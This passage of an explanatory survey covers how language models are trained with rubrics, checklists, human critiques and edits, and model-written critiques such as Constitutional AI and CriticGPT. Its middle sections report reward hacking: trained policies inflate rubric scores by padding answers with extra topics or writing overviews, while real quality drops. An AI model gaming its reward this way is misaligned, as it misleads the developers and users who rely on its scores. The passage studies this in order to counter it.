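*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) uses a similar approach for everyday instructions. A model reads several answers of varying quality and writes yes-or-no questions that cover the ways an answer could fail. It rates the importance of each question from 0 to 100. The same model then scores each answer 25 times on every question, and the researchers average the results. If a program can check a requirement, such as using the letter R at least three times, the program's result also counts. The scores determine which of two answers is preferred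 for DPO.

Suppose a parent writes that their two-month-old baby has a temperature of 38.5 °C and asks what to do. A rubric with Gunjal and colleagues' weights might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the parent to get medical help straight away | 1.0 | Met | Not met |
| Lists warning signs, such as drowsiness | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Explains how to check the temperature again | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
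| Recommends regular feeds | 0.3 | Not met | Met |

The weights add up to 2.3. Answer A scores 1.0 / 2.3 ≈ 0.43 and answer B scores 1.3 / 2.3 ≈ 0.57, so B wins although it leaves out the most important advice. If the first weight rises to 2.0, A scores 2.0 / 3.3 ≈ 0.61 and B scores 1.3 / 3.3 ≈ 0.39. A wins whenever the first weight exceeds 1.3.

### What rubrics improved

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with several kinds of reward and tested it on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The rubric results in this table use implicit aggregation:

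| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Clinicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Rubrics written without a reference answer were hardly better than overall ratings made with one. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the expert knowledge in the reference answer, though the rubric improves results further. HealthBench also scores answers with rubrics, so the test resembles the training. But training with rubrics also raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test that doesn't use rubrics, by up to 7 percent compared with training on overall ratings.

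The weights mattered surprisingly little. In a separate comparison, removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2 to 38.8 percent, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the pitfalls did not help because models are bad at anticipating which mistakes will matter. Careless wording may be another reason. Their method gives credit for meeting a pitfall criterion, but one in their sample rubric begins "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection", so a judge who took it literally would reward an answer for leaving out a safety warning.

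Checklist training improved a slightly different version of Qwen2.5-7B on all five benchmarks in that study. Its score on InFoBench, which tests following detailed instructions, rose from 78.1 to 84.1 percent. Training on a leading reward model produced larger gains on one general chat benchmark but worse results on two instruction-following ones. The paper's title is therefore a little too strong, though checklists seem safer when requests contain many specific requirements.

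Early in that project, models sometimes learned to write an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself. The researchers gave every checklist an additional criterion, with the maximum weight, that required a direct response without irrelevant material.

### Higher scores and worse answers

In several 2026 experiments, longer training raised rubric scores while the answers got worse. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The judge may give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or the rubric may leave out something important.

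To measure the first, they counted how often three stronger models all disagreed with the training judge when it marked a criterion as newly met. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 percent during medical training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 percent. Typical mistakes included accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, and crediting a claim that the answer implied but never stated.

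A better judge did not solve the second problem. After medical training with the stronger judge, the three models preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8 percent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy's answers on 78.4 percent when they did not. On seven-point scales, completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

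The rubrics help to explain this, because about 90 percent of their weight rewarded an answer for including something and only about 9 percent covered whether claims were true or whether the answer avoided something undesirable. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or bore a reader. Mahmoud and colleagues rightly call this evidence correlational, since they did not train on rubrics with a different balance.

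*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and used a model judge to score its answers for coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria, while appropriateness is based on separate criteria that physicians agreed on, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

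The researchers also edited the untrained model's answers and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. A policy can therefore gain more reward by mentioning extra topics than by getting the main decision right.

They then kept the criteria and changed other parts of the training:

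| Medical training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One mark for the whole rubric | 36.7 | 34.9 |

A new weight reversed the ranking of the two answers about the feverish baby, but new weights didn't help in training, probably because GRPO compares attempts at the same prompt. If every attempt leaves out the urgent advice, its weight makes no difference to their ranking, and training still rewards whichever attempt collects the most points on minor criteria.

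Grouping changes how much a minor point is worth. Suppose the urgent advice and the warning signs form one group, worth 1.7, and the other two criteria form another, worth 0.6. Answer B then scores 0.26, and adding the urgent advice raises it to 1, whereas under the plain sum the same addition raises it from 0.57 to 1. Answer A drops to 0 because it omits the warning signs, so grouping can heavily penalise a short answer that gets the main decision right.

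Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The paper's full method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as one description and adds a condition under which it fails, such as delaying urgent care. ProRubric reached 36.8 on appropriateness, still far below the untrained model. Adding up the criteria is evidently part of the problem, but Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation could still account for much of the loss.

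Imitation, here training on sample answers supplied with the same rubric dataset, did better than any of these methods. It raised appropriateness to 66.3 and coverage to about 35, although accuracy on a medical exam fell from 65.2 to 59.5 percent. Developers who already have good sample answers should probably try imitation before training on a rubric.

The damage also depends on the subject. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Two model judges that saw no rubric almost always preferred the trained writing model. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

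### Stopping early and changing the criteria

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) randomly omits some criteria at each training step, usually 30 to 50 percent of them. All attempts at a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores are still comparable. A policy that opens each answer with a summary to satisfy "well-organized" then no longer earns that criterion's reward every time.

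The researchers trained on scores from GPT-4o-mini and periodically checked the answers with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which cost about 20 times as much. When no criteria were dropped, Qwen3-8B's score from the stronger judge on a science benchmark peaked at 67.5 percent but averaged 50.4 percent late in training. Dropping about half the criteria raised the late average to 57.4 percent. In medicine the gain was smaller, from 28.2 to 30.1 percent.

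Similar criteria can weaken the method. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has an independent 50 percent chance of being left out, all three are left out only 12.5 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried leaving out similar criteria together, which improved the results further.

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. The peaks were about the same with and without dropout, so stopping near the peak would have worked better than continuing with dropout. Stopping there requires a reliable warning, which the training judge's score can't provide because it keeps rising, and a stronger judge is expensive.

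Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge. They have the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measure the probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. In their four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 training steps of when the stronger judges' score did. However, it can only reveal problems that the rubric covers.

Other researchers rewrite the criteria during training. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) points out that a fixed criterion no longer separates better attempts from worse ones once every attempt meets it. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) trained a model to search for sources and write long research reports. At each training step, another model read several attempts and the material found in each, then proposed new criteria. Some rewarded newly discovered information,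 while others penalised bad habits, such as copying sources word for word to improve the citation score. The system kept the criteria on which the attempts' scores differed most.

Without these changing criteria, average performance was up to 2 points lower, and the gap grew as training continued. This difference is modest compared with the overall gain from reinforcement learning, a rise from 53.9 to 65.6. The starting rubrics were already unusually good because a model wrote them after searching the web. In a shorter experiment, training with such rubrics gave an average score of 56.7, compared with 55.6 for rubrics written without a search.

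*RubricArmor* (2026), from October, repairs weak rubrics before reinforcement learning begins, and developers could combine it with dropout or changing criteria.

Criteria that change during training can also drift away from what matters. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) warns of feedback loops when the rubric and the policy adapt to each other. In one setting of *EvoLM* (2026), a system of this kind, the share of criteria that check correctness fell from 26.0 to 9.7 percent during training. The average rubric grew from 4.9 to 11.4 criteria, so the number of correctness criteria stayed slightly above one per rubric. *EvoLM* treats the longer rubrics as an improvement, but when scores are combined in a weighted sum, longer rubrics give a policy more ways to make up for a wrong answer.

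## Critiques and corrections written by people

A rubric covers only the faults its author thought of, but someone who reads the finished answer can point out any fault in it or correct the answer themselves. Researchers can train a model to imitate the corrected answer. A critique is neither a target text nor a score, so they had to find other ways to train on it.

### Ten ways a teacher can reply

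*Dialog-based Language Learning* (Weston, 2016) made the first broad comparison of forms of feedback. A small network read a few sentences about where people had gone and learned to answer questions such as "Where is Mary?" A scripted teacher responded to each answer in the training data. Correct answers often also received a reward, which was separate from the text and which Weston compares to a nod.

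Weston tried two main ways of learning. In one, the network imitated the answers that earned rewards, and in the other, it learned to predict the teacher's reply. The table shows the network's accuracy after training on 1,000 questions. In most of the training data, only 10 percent of the answers were right. In the example, Mary is in the kitchen, and the wrong answer is "bedroom".

| Form of feedback | Reply to the wrong answer | Imitating rewarded answers | Predicting the reply | Both |
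|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Watching an expert | None, since the expert is always right | 100% | 30% | 99% |
| 2. Right or wrong | "No, that's incorrect" | 92% | 54% | 92% |
| 3. Correct answer | "No, the answer is kitchen" | 96% | 96% | 100% |
| 4. Hint | "No, they are downstairs" | 91% | 99% | 100% |
| 5. Supporting fact | "No, because Mary travelled to the kitchen" | 96% | 99% | 99% |
| 6. Correct answer, half the rewards | Same as 3 | 81% | 100% | 100% |
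| 7. Correct answer, no rewards | Same as 3 | 22% | 98% | 99% |
| 8. Mixture of 1 and 2 | Same as 2 | 98% | 64% | 98% |
| 9. Correct answer on request | The answer, once the learner asks for help | 89% | 15% | 90% |
| 10. Supporting fact on request | The fact, once the learner asks for help | 96% | 30% | 95% |

The network still reached 98 percent without any rewards, by learning to predict replies. It first assigned a probability to each possible answer. It then added a marker for the answer given, weighted by that answer's probability, and used the result to predict the reply. If "kitchen" had a high probability and the given answer was "bedroom", the marker was weak, so the network predicted a "no". Good predictions therefore required accurate probabilities for the answers. After training, Weston removed the part that predicted replies, and the rest of the network could answer questions.

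Predicting replies worked less well when the wrong answers followed a pattern. In a version of form 2 where half the training answers were right, it gave 93 percent accuracy, but this fell to 68 percent when half of the wrong answers were "bathroom".

Borges and colleagues object that the forms overlap, and the table shows this. Forms 3, 6 and 7 differ only in their rewards, form 8 combines two others, and forms 9 and 10 add a request for help to forms 3 and 5. The supporting fact contains the answer, the kitchen, so its high score doesn't show that explanations help more than answers. The low score for form 9 is also weak evidence about corrections, because Weston attributes it to the request for help, which separates the question from the useful reply.

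Weston also used a much larger set of questions about films. Predicting replies gave 57 percent accuracy when the replies included correct answers, 58 percent when they included hints, 44 percent when they included supporting facts and 34 percent when they said only right or wrong. Richer replies helped, but these experiments can't show which part of a reply was responsible.

### Turning a critique into a better answer

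Large language models made a more direct method possible, because they can read a critique and revise an answer accordingly. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, used this ability to produce training data. They later named the method imitation learning from language feedback, or ILF:

1. A model answers a request.
2. A person writes a critique of the answer.
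3. A model reads the request, the answer and the critique, and writes several revisions.
4. A scoring method picks the revision that uses the critique best.
5. Training makes that revision more probable given the request alone.

For the counting program, the critique might be "The list starts at 0 and leaves out n." If one of the revisions contains `range(1, n + 1)`, training makes the model more likely to write that program for the next user without needing a critique.

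The third step depends on a capable model. When the researchers asked models to remove specific offensive words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model produced exactly the right sentence 38.5 percent of the time. A version with about 6.7 billion weights did so less than 9 percent of the time, and smaller ones less than 2 percent.

In the 2022 experiment, the researchers themselves wrote critiques of 100 summaries of Reddit posts. A GPT-3 model trained on summaries revised in response to the critiques summarised 100 new posts, and evaluators preferred its summaries to those by Reddit users 51 percent of the time. They preferred the summaries of a model trained on the unrevised versions 44 percent of the time. Each figure has a standard error of 5 points, so the experiment was too small to establish a difference between the two models.

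### The larger summarisation experiment

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with hired annotators and 5,000 posts. For each post, an annotator compared two summaries, described the most important fault in a third, and wrote an ideal summary. This let the researchers compare several kinds of feedback on the same posts. Collecting the data and evaluating the results cost about $40,000.

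They also changed how they picked the best of five revisions. In 2022 they had chosen the one whose meaning was closest to the critique, according to a model that measures similarity between texts. This did no better than chance on the new critiques, which were more varied. They now asked a language model whether each revision used the critique, and calculated

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

averaged over five wordings of the question. The chosen revision beat a random one 56 percent of the time. Simply choosing the longest revision would have won 65 percent of the time, perhaps because 77 percent of the critiques were about how well the summary covered the post.

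Evaluators then compared models' summaries of 698 new posts with summaries written by the annotators. Summaries from an InstructGPT model without further training won 22.5 percent of the time. GPT-3's summaries won 27.3 percent of the time after training on unrevised summaries, 28.9 percent after training on the annotators' summaries, and 31.3 percent after training on revisions.

Scheurer and colleagues conclude that ILF outperforms training on human summaries. The evidence is weak, because the lead of 2.4 points is small relative to standard errors of 1.7, and it shrank to 0.6 in a second evaluation. But even a tie is interesting, since the annotators' summaries were much better than the revisions. One likely reason is that the revisions were easier for GPT-3 to learn, because they were closer to text it was already likely to produce.

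Comparisons contributed more than critiques in that second evaluation. The researchers trained a reward model on the annotators' comparisons and used it to pick the best of 64 InstructGPT summaries. These beat the annotators' own summaries 45.1 percent of the time, while summaries from ILF alone did so 36.0 percent of the time. Picking the best of 64 summaries from the ILF model raised the figure to 50.8 percent, about level with the annotators, but generating 64 summaries for every request takes a lot of computation.

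The critiques also accounted for only part of the improvement in the revisions. Revisions written without a critique beat the original summaries 59.4 percent of the time, and those written with one did so 63.9 percent of the time. Selecting the best of five revisions written with a critique raised the rate to 69.1 percent. These selected revisions fixed the main fault named in the critique 57.4 percent of the time, compared with 30.8 percent for revisions written without seeing it.

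The promising result from 100 critiques did not recur. With 100 posts, training on revisions did no better than training on unrevised summaries (19.6 percent each), and both did worse than InstructGPT. The annotators' summaries were harder to beat than the Reddit users' own, which explains the lower percentages but not the change in ranking. In 2022 the researchers had also written critiques that said how to improve the summary, and had judged the results themselves.

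### Critiques of code

Programs can be selected by running tests on them. *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) used short Python tasks that CodeGen, an open model with 6.1 billion weights, had failed 30 times in a row. One program was supposed to add up the three smallest positive numbers in a list but included negative ones. An annotator explained this in a critique and told the model to ignore negatives and 0. Annotators also repaired each program, changing as little as possible.

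CodeGen could hardly use the critiques at first, and only 2 percent of its revisions passed the tests. The researchers trained a copy of it on 44 human repairs, which raised the figure to 19 percent. This copy then produced at least one working program for 78 of 128 further tasks. Finally, they trained the original CodeGen on those 78 programs and tested it on 100 new tasks:

| Programs used for training | Attempts that pass | At least one of ten attempts passes |
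|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| Reference solutions | 22% | 63% |
| People's repairs | 33% | 68% |
| CodeGen's repairs from people's critiques | 36% | 68% |

The difference between the last two rows is too small to show that critiques are better than corrections, and the repair model had learned from corrections. The results show more clearly that repairs of CodeGen's own programs helped more than reference solutions did. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the reference solutions were less like the code CodeGen normally writes. They also found that critiques covering more bugs led to fewer successful repairs.

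### Separate models for critiques and edits

NVIDIA later collected far more data of this kind for *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), as part of the same effort that produced the HelpSteer3-Preference comparisons. It recruited more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. For each answer, three to five people each wrote a critique of 50 to 250 words. Other annotators then edited some of the answers, using the three critiques that agreed most. The cleaned data contains critiques of 81,642 answers and edited versions of 14,461.

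Wang and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3.3 70B to write critiques and another to edit answers using those critiques. At first, the edit model returned about 30 percent of answers unchanged, even when the critiques described clear faults. Human edits keep much of the original text, so a model trained to imitate them can get most tokens right by copying. The researchers therefore trained a reward model to score good edits above both poor edits and unchanged answers. Reinforcement learning with this reward model stopped the copying.

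The finished system revises answers in context. One model answers the request, a second writes ten critiques, and a third edits the answer using up to three of them. The system raised Llama 3.3's score on Arena Hard from 62.4 to 74.8, but raised the stronger Nemotron 70B's only from 85.0 to 87.0. Each score has a margin of error of about 1.5 points.

More computation brought larger gains. The researchers generated eight Nemotron answers, edited each using about 16 useful critiques, and used a reward model to choose the best result. This scored 91.0, compared with 88.5 for choosing among 16 unedited answers with a similar amount of computation. A newer selection model raised the score to 92.7, slightly above the 92.3 of DeepSeek R1, a leading reasoning model in March 2025.

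To measure the effect of critiques, the researchers trained an edit model that received none. It scored 84.5 on Arena Hard, compared with 86.4 for an otherwise similar model that received critiques. On AlpacaEval, which has easier questions, the model without critiques scored higher, 67.4 to 64.4. Critiques may therefore be useful mainly for hard requests, though the two models' margins of error on Arena Hard overlap.

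The human evaluation covered only 44 prompts. Annotators preferred the full system's answer 16 times and the original 7 times, and rated the two about the same 21 times. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 7 would occur about 9 percent of the time.

Wang and colleagues also trained models on the improved answers, so that they would do better without the extra steps. Nemotron, which had written the first drafts, rose from 85.0 to 88.4. Llama 3.3 rose from 62.4 to 88.8, but much of that gain may have come from imitating Nemotron, which already scored much higher.

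### A critique and a correction of the same answer

For the counting program, the critique "The list starts at 0" gives a reason but covers only one of the two faults. A model that follows it literally might write `range(1, n)`, which still leaves out n. The correction `range(1, n + 1)` fixes both faults without explaining either. A critique can express a rule that applies to other programs, but the model has to be good enough to use it, whereas even a weak model can imitate a correction.

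Writing a critique can take almost as long as writing an ideal output. In the 2023 summarisation experiment, annotators took about 62 seconds to compare two summaries, 183 to write a critique and 196 to write an ideal summary from scratch. The gap between the last two would probably be larger for longer texts. Chen and colleagues expected critiques of code to take less work than repairs, which may require testing and reading documentation. But they report only the total for both, which averaged 27 minutes and $23.

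A critique can be accurate and still too vague to use. Many of the critiques by NVIDIA's model described an answer's quality without suggesting improvements. Wang and colleagues estimate that only about two in ten were useful. They later generated more critiques and ranked them by how often words such as "however" and "lack" appeared.

Edits can mislead by mixing repairs with personal taste. Someone who fixes the limits of `range` might also rename the function, and a model trained on the result will learn both changes. At first, NVIDIA's editors often ignored the critiques and changed whatever they thought needed changing. These edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, perhaps because deleting text is easier than writing it.

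Both research teams tried to limit this problem. Chen and colleagues discarded repairs that changed half or more of a program. NVIDIA's editors had to summarise their changes, and a model checked which critiques each summary addressed. It seems worth collecting critiques and edits together, if only because each can be checked against the other.

### Learning from users' own edits

When users edit a draft for their own use, their taste may be exactly what the model should learn. They make these edits anyway, so developers don't have to pay for them. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) point out that a single edit can support three kinds of training. Suppose a user changes "Dear Ms Lee, I hope this finds you well" to "Hi Ana". Developers can train the model to imitate the new greeting, to prefer it to the old one, or to write drafts that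 need less editing.

Imitation works best when users edit thoroughly. If they fix only the worst problem, the edited text still contains the others, and the model learns to reproduce them. Misra and colleagues prove that the error left after training on plenty of edits is at most proportional to

(1 − γ) · D

where D is the distance between the original model and the ideal one, and γ is the lowest probability that a user's edit produces the ideal text. Training on preferences avoids this term, since it only assumes that edits tend to improve the text, according to a particular formula. But it needs data that covers the relevant answers well.

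They tested this with simulated users. Llama 3.1 8B wrote summaries and emails, and the larger Qwen3 32B edited them according to hidden preferences, such as bullet points or a question-and-answer style. Thorough users enforced every preference, while casual users enforced only some. After training, each model wrote 200 texts for a thorough user. The table shows the average amount of editing relative to the length of the model's text, so lower is better:

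| Training | Summaries, thorough editors | Summaries, casual editors | Emails, thorough editors | Emails, casual editors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and preferences together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Switching between the three trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

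As the theory predicts, imitation helped much more with summaries when the editors were thorough. DPO did best on emails but made summaries worse in one case. Models trained with it also tended to repeat text until they reached the length limit. Combining the two methods worked very well for summaries but hardly helped with emails from casual editors.

The method in the last row uses all three trained models and gradually favours whichever one needs the least editing. Misra and colleagues recommend it because it had the smallest worst-case gap from the best method. That gap was 0.159, only slightly below the combined method's 0.161. They found reinforcement learning on the amount of editing difficult to implement and did not test it.

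Real users are also less consistent than simulated ones. The method counts an unedited draft as perfect, but a user may leave a poor draft alone because they are busy or have decided not to send it. Misra and colleagues leave a study with real users to future work.

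## Critiques written by models

Human critiques are slow to collect. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), experienced programmers paid by OpenAI to review answers containing code took a median of about 50 minutes per critique. People also miss errors, especially in confidently worded answers or in subjects they don't know well. A model can write a critique in seconds, so developers have tried to give models much of this work.

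Researchers have disputed since 2023 whether models can usefully criticise their own answers. The obvious objection is that a model able to recognise its mistake should have avoided making it.

### Criticism against written principles

Anthropic wanted a chatbot that declined harmful requests and explained why. Its earlier model often gave evasive replies because crowdworkers had rewarded them, and changing the goal meant collecting new labels. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human labels about harm with 16 short written principles.

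In an example from "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback", a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app. The researchers then ask the model to identify anything harmful or illegal in its answer. It replies that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be against the law. When they ask it to rewrite the answer, it advises the user not to do it. The researchers removed the first answer and the critique, and trained a model to give the revised answer straight away. They used 182,831 prompts with four rounds of revision each, and drew a principle at random to guide each round.

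In a second stage, the trained model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model chose the less harmful one according to a principle. Bai and colleagues combined these choices with 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness, trained a reward model on both, and used it for reinforcement learning, as in ordinary RLHF.

Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than models trained on human labels about harm, and about as helpful. It was almost never evasive. The test somewhat favoured it, because crowdworkers were told to prefer an explained refusal to an evasive one, while the older models had been trained on labels collected before that instruction was introduced. Too much training produced stock phrases, such as telling users they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

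When Bai and colleagues asked for a revision without a critique, small models did worse, but large ones did about as well. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. The request for a revision already specifies what to remove, so the principle it states probably accounts for most of the improvement.

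### One model as writer and critic

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar loop without any training. One model writes an answer, then criticises and revises it up to four times, with all the earlier drafts and critiques in its prompt. In one example, a program adds the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. In its critique, the model writes that this is slow and suggests the formula n(n + 1)/2, which it then uses in the revision.

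After revision, the share of programs that GPT-4 sped up rose from 27.3 to 36.0 percent. In dialogue, judges preferred its revised replies 74.6 percent of the time and its first drafts 25.4 percent. Madaan and colleagues count this as a gain of 49.2 points, but the two figures are shares of the same vote. Their main result, an average gain of about 20 points, therefore combines vote margins with gains on measures such as accuracy.

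They also varied the feedback on three tasks. Specific feedback named a problem and a remedy, while generic feedback was a remark such as "Improve the efficiency of the code":

| Task | Specific feedback | Generic feedback | No feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 27.5 | 26.0 | 24.8 |
| Reversing the sentiment of a review | 43.2 | 31.2 | 0 |
| Inventing acronyms | 56.4 | 54.0 | 48.0 |

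For the programs, the same model's first drafts scored 23.9. Trying again without feedback raised the score by 0.9 points, generic feedback added another 1.2, and specific feedback added a further 1.5, for a total gain of 3.6. Specific feedback helped most in all three tasks, but its advantage over generic feedback was large only for reviews.

Scores in mathematics hardly improved, with GPT-4's rising from 92.9 to 93.1 percent. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94 percent of the problems. About a quarter of its answers were wrong, so it must have approved at least three-quarters of the wrong ones. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failed revisions of programs and mathematics answers. The critique put the error in the wrong place in 33 percent of them and suggested an unsuitable fix in 61 percent. The model mishandled good advice in only 6 percent.

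### Why a second look can lower accuracy

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced one of Self-Refine's successes to its prompts. The task was to write text using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt did not clearly require all of them, but the feedback prompt included a question about which ones were missing. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, first drafts covered 81.8 percent of the words, compared with 67.0 percent after revision in the original experiment. Revising the new drafts lowered coverage to 75.1 percent.

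They then tested reasoning on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test:

| Model and test | First answer | After one revision | After two revisions | Revising only wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
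| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The last column partly explains the earlier optimism. Researchers had used the answer key to stop the model from changing correct answers, so accuracy could not fall. Under that rule, even random guessing would raise accuracy on a multiple-choice test. Without the key, GPT-3.5 often changed correct answers to wrong ones, partly because it was prompted to find problems. With GPT-4 Turbo, a later version, more neutral prompts lowered accuracy less, but none raised it.

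Revision can also be less accurate than other uses of the same computation. When three copies of ChatGPT criticised one another's answers over two rounds, producing nine answers in total, they scored 83.0 percent on GSM8K. Taking the most common of nine separately generated answers gave 88.2 percent.

A critic that shares the writer's blind spots will miss the same errors. A model that wrongly believes `range(n)` starts at 1 will write a faulty counting program and then approve it for the same reason. Tayal and colleagues point out that internal feedback cannot supply knowledge the model lacks, and that debate between models helps only if they are different enough. A failed test or a user's complaint can give the model new information.

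Even a critic that finds some errors can lower accuracy. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, writes the change as

change in accuracy = (1 − A) · R − A · H

where A is the accuracy of the first answers, R is the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and H is the share of correct answers that it spoils. Suppose R is 30 percent and H is 2 percent. A model that starts at 50 percent gains 14 points, but one that starts at 95 percent loses 0.4. At 95 percent there are 19 correct answers for every wrong one, so R has to be more than 19 times H before revision pays. Strong models therefore need very cautious critics.

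### When criticism is easier than writing

Some faults are much easier to spot than to avoid. Anyone can test the counting program with n = 1 and see that it returns a list containing only 0. A writer who has to include 30 required words may forget one, but a critic can check for each in turn. Huang and colleagues accept that models can often recognize offensive or unsafe answers despite having difficulty finding errors in reasoning, which helps to explain why Constitutional AI worked.

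A critic can also read the same answer many times. One real fault is enough to reject a mathematical proof, so if each reading has a 30 percent chance of finding it, ten independent readings have a 97 percent chance of finding it at least once. Repetition doesn't help when the critic has no chance of finding the fault on any reading.

Checking someone else's criticism is often easier than finding the flaws unaided, because the checker knows where to look. People and models can therefore divide the work.

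### A critic trained on inserted bugs

OpenAI built CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to help people judge code. To train it, McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's programs and describe each one. The contractors were supposed to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then ranked several critiques of the altered program. Because they knew of at least one real bug, they could tell whether a critique had found it, and they agreed with one another more often. The rest of the training followed the usual RLHF steps. A search over 28 candidate critiques picked the final one.

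One program was supposed to open files only inside the directory `/safedir`. It checked whether the file's path began with `/safedir`, so a file in a directory called `/safedir2` would also pass. CriticGPT identified this flaw but exaggerated the seriousness of other features of the same program.

CriticGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and could run the code. On bugs that ChatGPT itself had made, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. But someone had already caught all of these bugs, so the test left out errors that people overlook.

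CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. Contractors who started from its draft often deleted comments and occasionally added their own. Their critiques were more complete than those of people working alone and contained fewer invented or trivial problems than CriticGPT's. Raters preferred them to purely human critiques 60 percent of the time.

The researchers then ran the critic on answers from ChatGPT's training data that one person had rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. Where it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique and found a serious fault in 24 percent of cases. Second reviewers working without critiques found such faults in only 6 percent of "flawless" answers. The comparison is not quite fair, because the critic had selected the cases in the first group, but finding bad labels this way is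 still useful.

The critics helped much less with hard competition problems. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct, without running them, and an early critic made no significant difference. The researchers had generated many programs to find convincing wrong ones, but gave the critic only one attempt to find the fault. When errors are this well hidden, a critic may need about as much computation as was used to produce the programs.

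### Guided and unguided revision

The models in Huang and colleagues' experiments are now several generations old. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *RefineBench*, tested 34 newer ones on 1,000 problems, including law essays, mathematics and humanities questions. Each problem has a checklist, much like a rubric, with about ten yes-or-no questions on average. An answer passes only if it meets every item, according to GPT-4.1. In unguided revision the model decides for itself what to change and when to stop. In guided revision it learns which items it missed. The table shows the share of problems passed at first and on the fifth turn:

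| Model | First answer | Unguided | Guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1% | 7.9% | 91.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that models can fix flaws in their answers but cannot find them. To test this, they showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole checklist without saying which items it had missed, and it reached 75.8 percent. When they revealed only half the items, models fixed those and made little progress on the rest.

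This is good evidence that models use the guidance, but weaker evidence that they are bad at finding errors, because most of the checklists came from reference answers. An item may therefore reveal part of the solution or a requirement that the question didn't state. Huang and colleagues had found the same weakness in Self-Refine. The models also improved on their own in law, where Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0.

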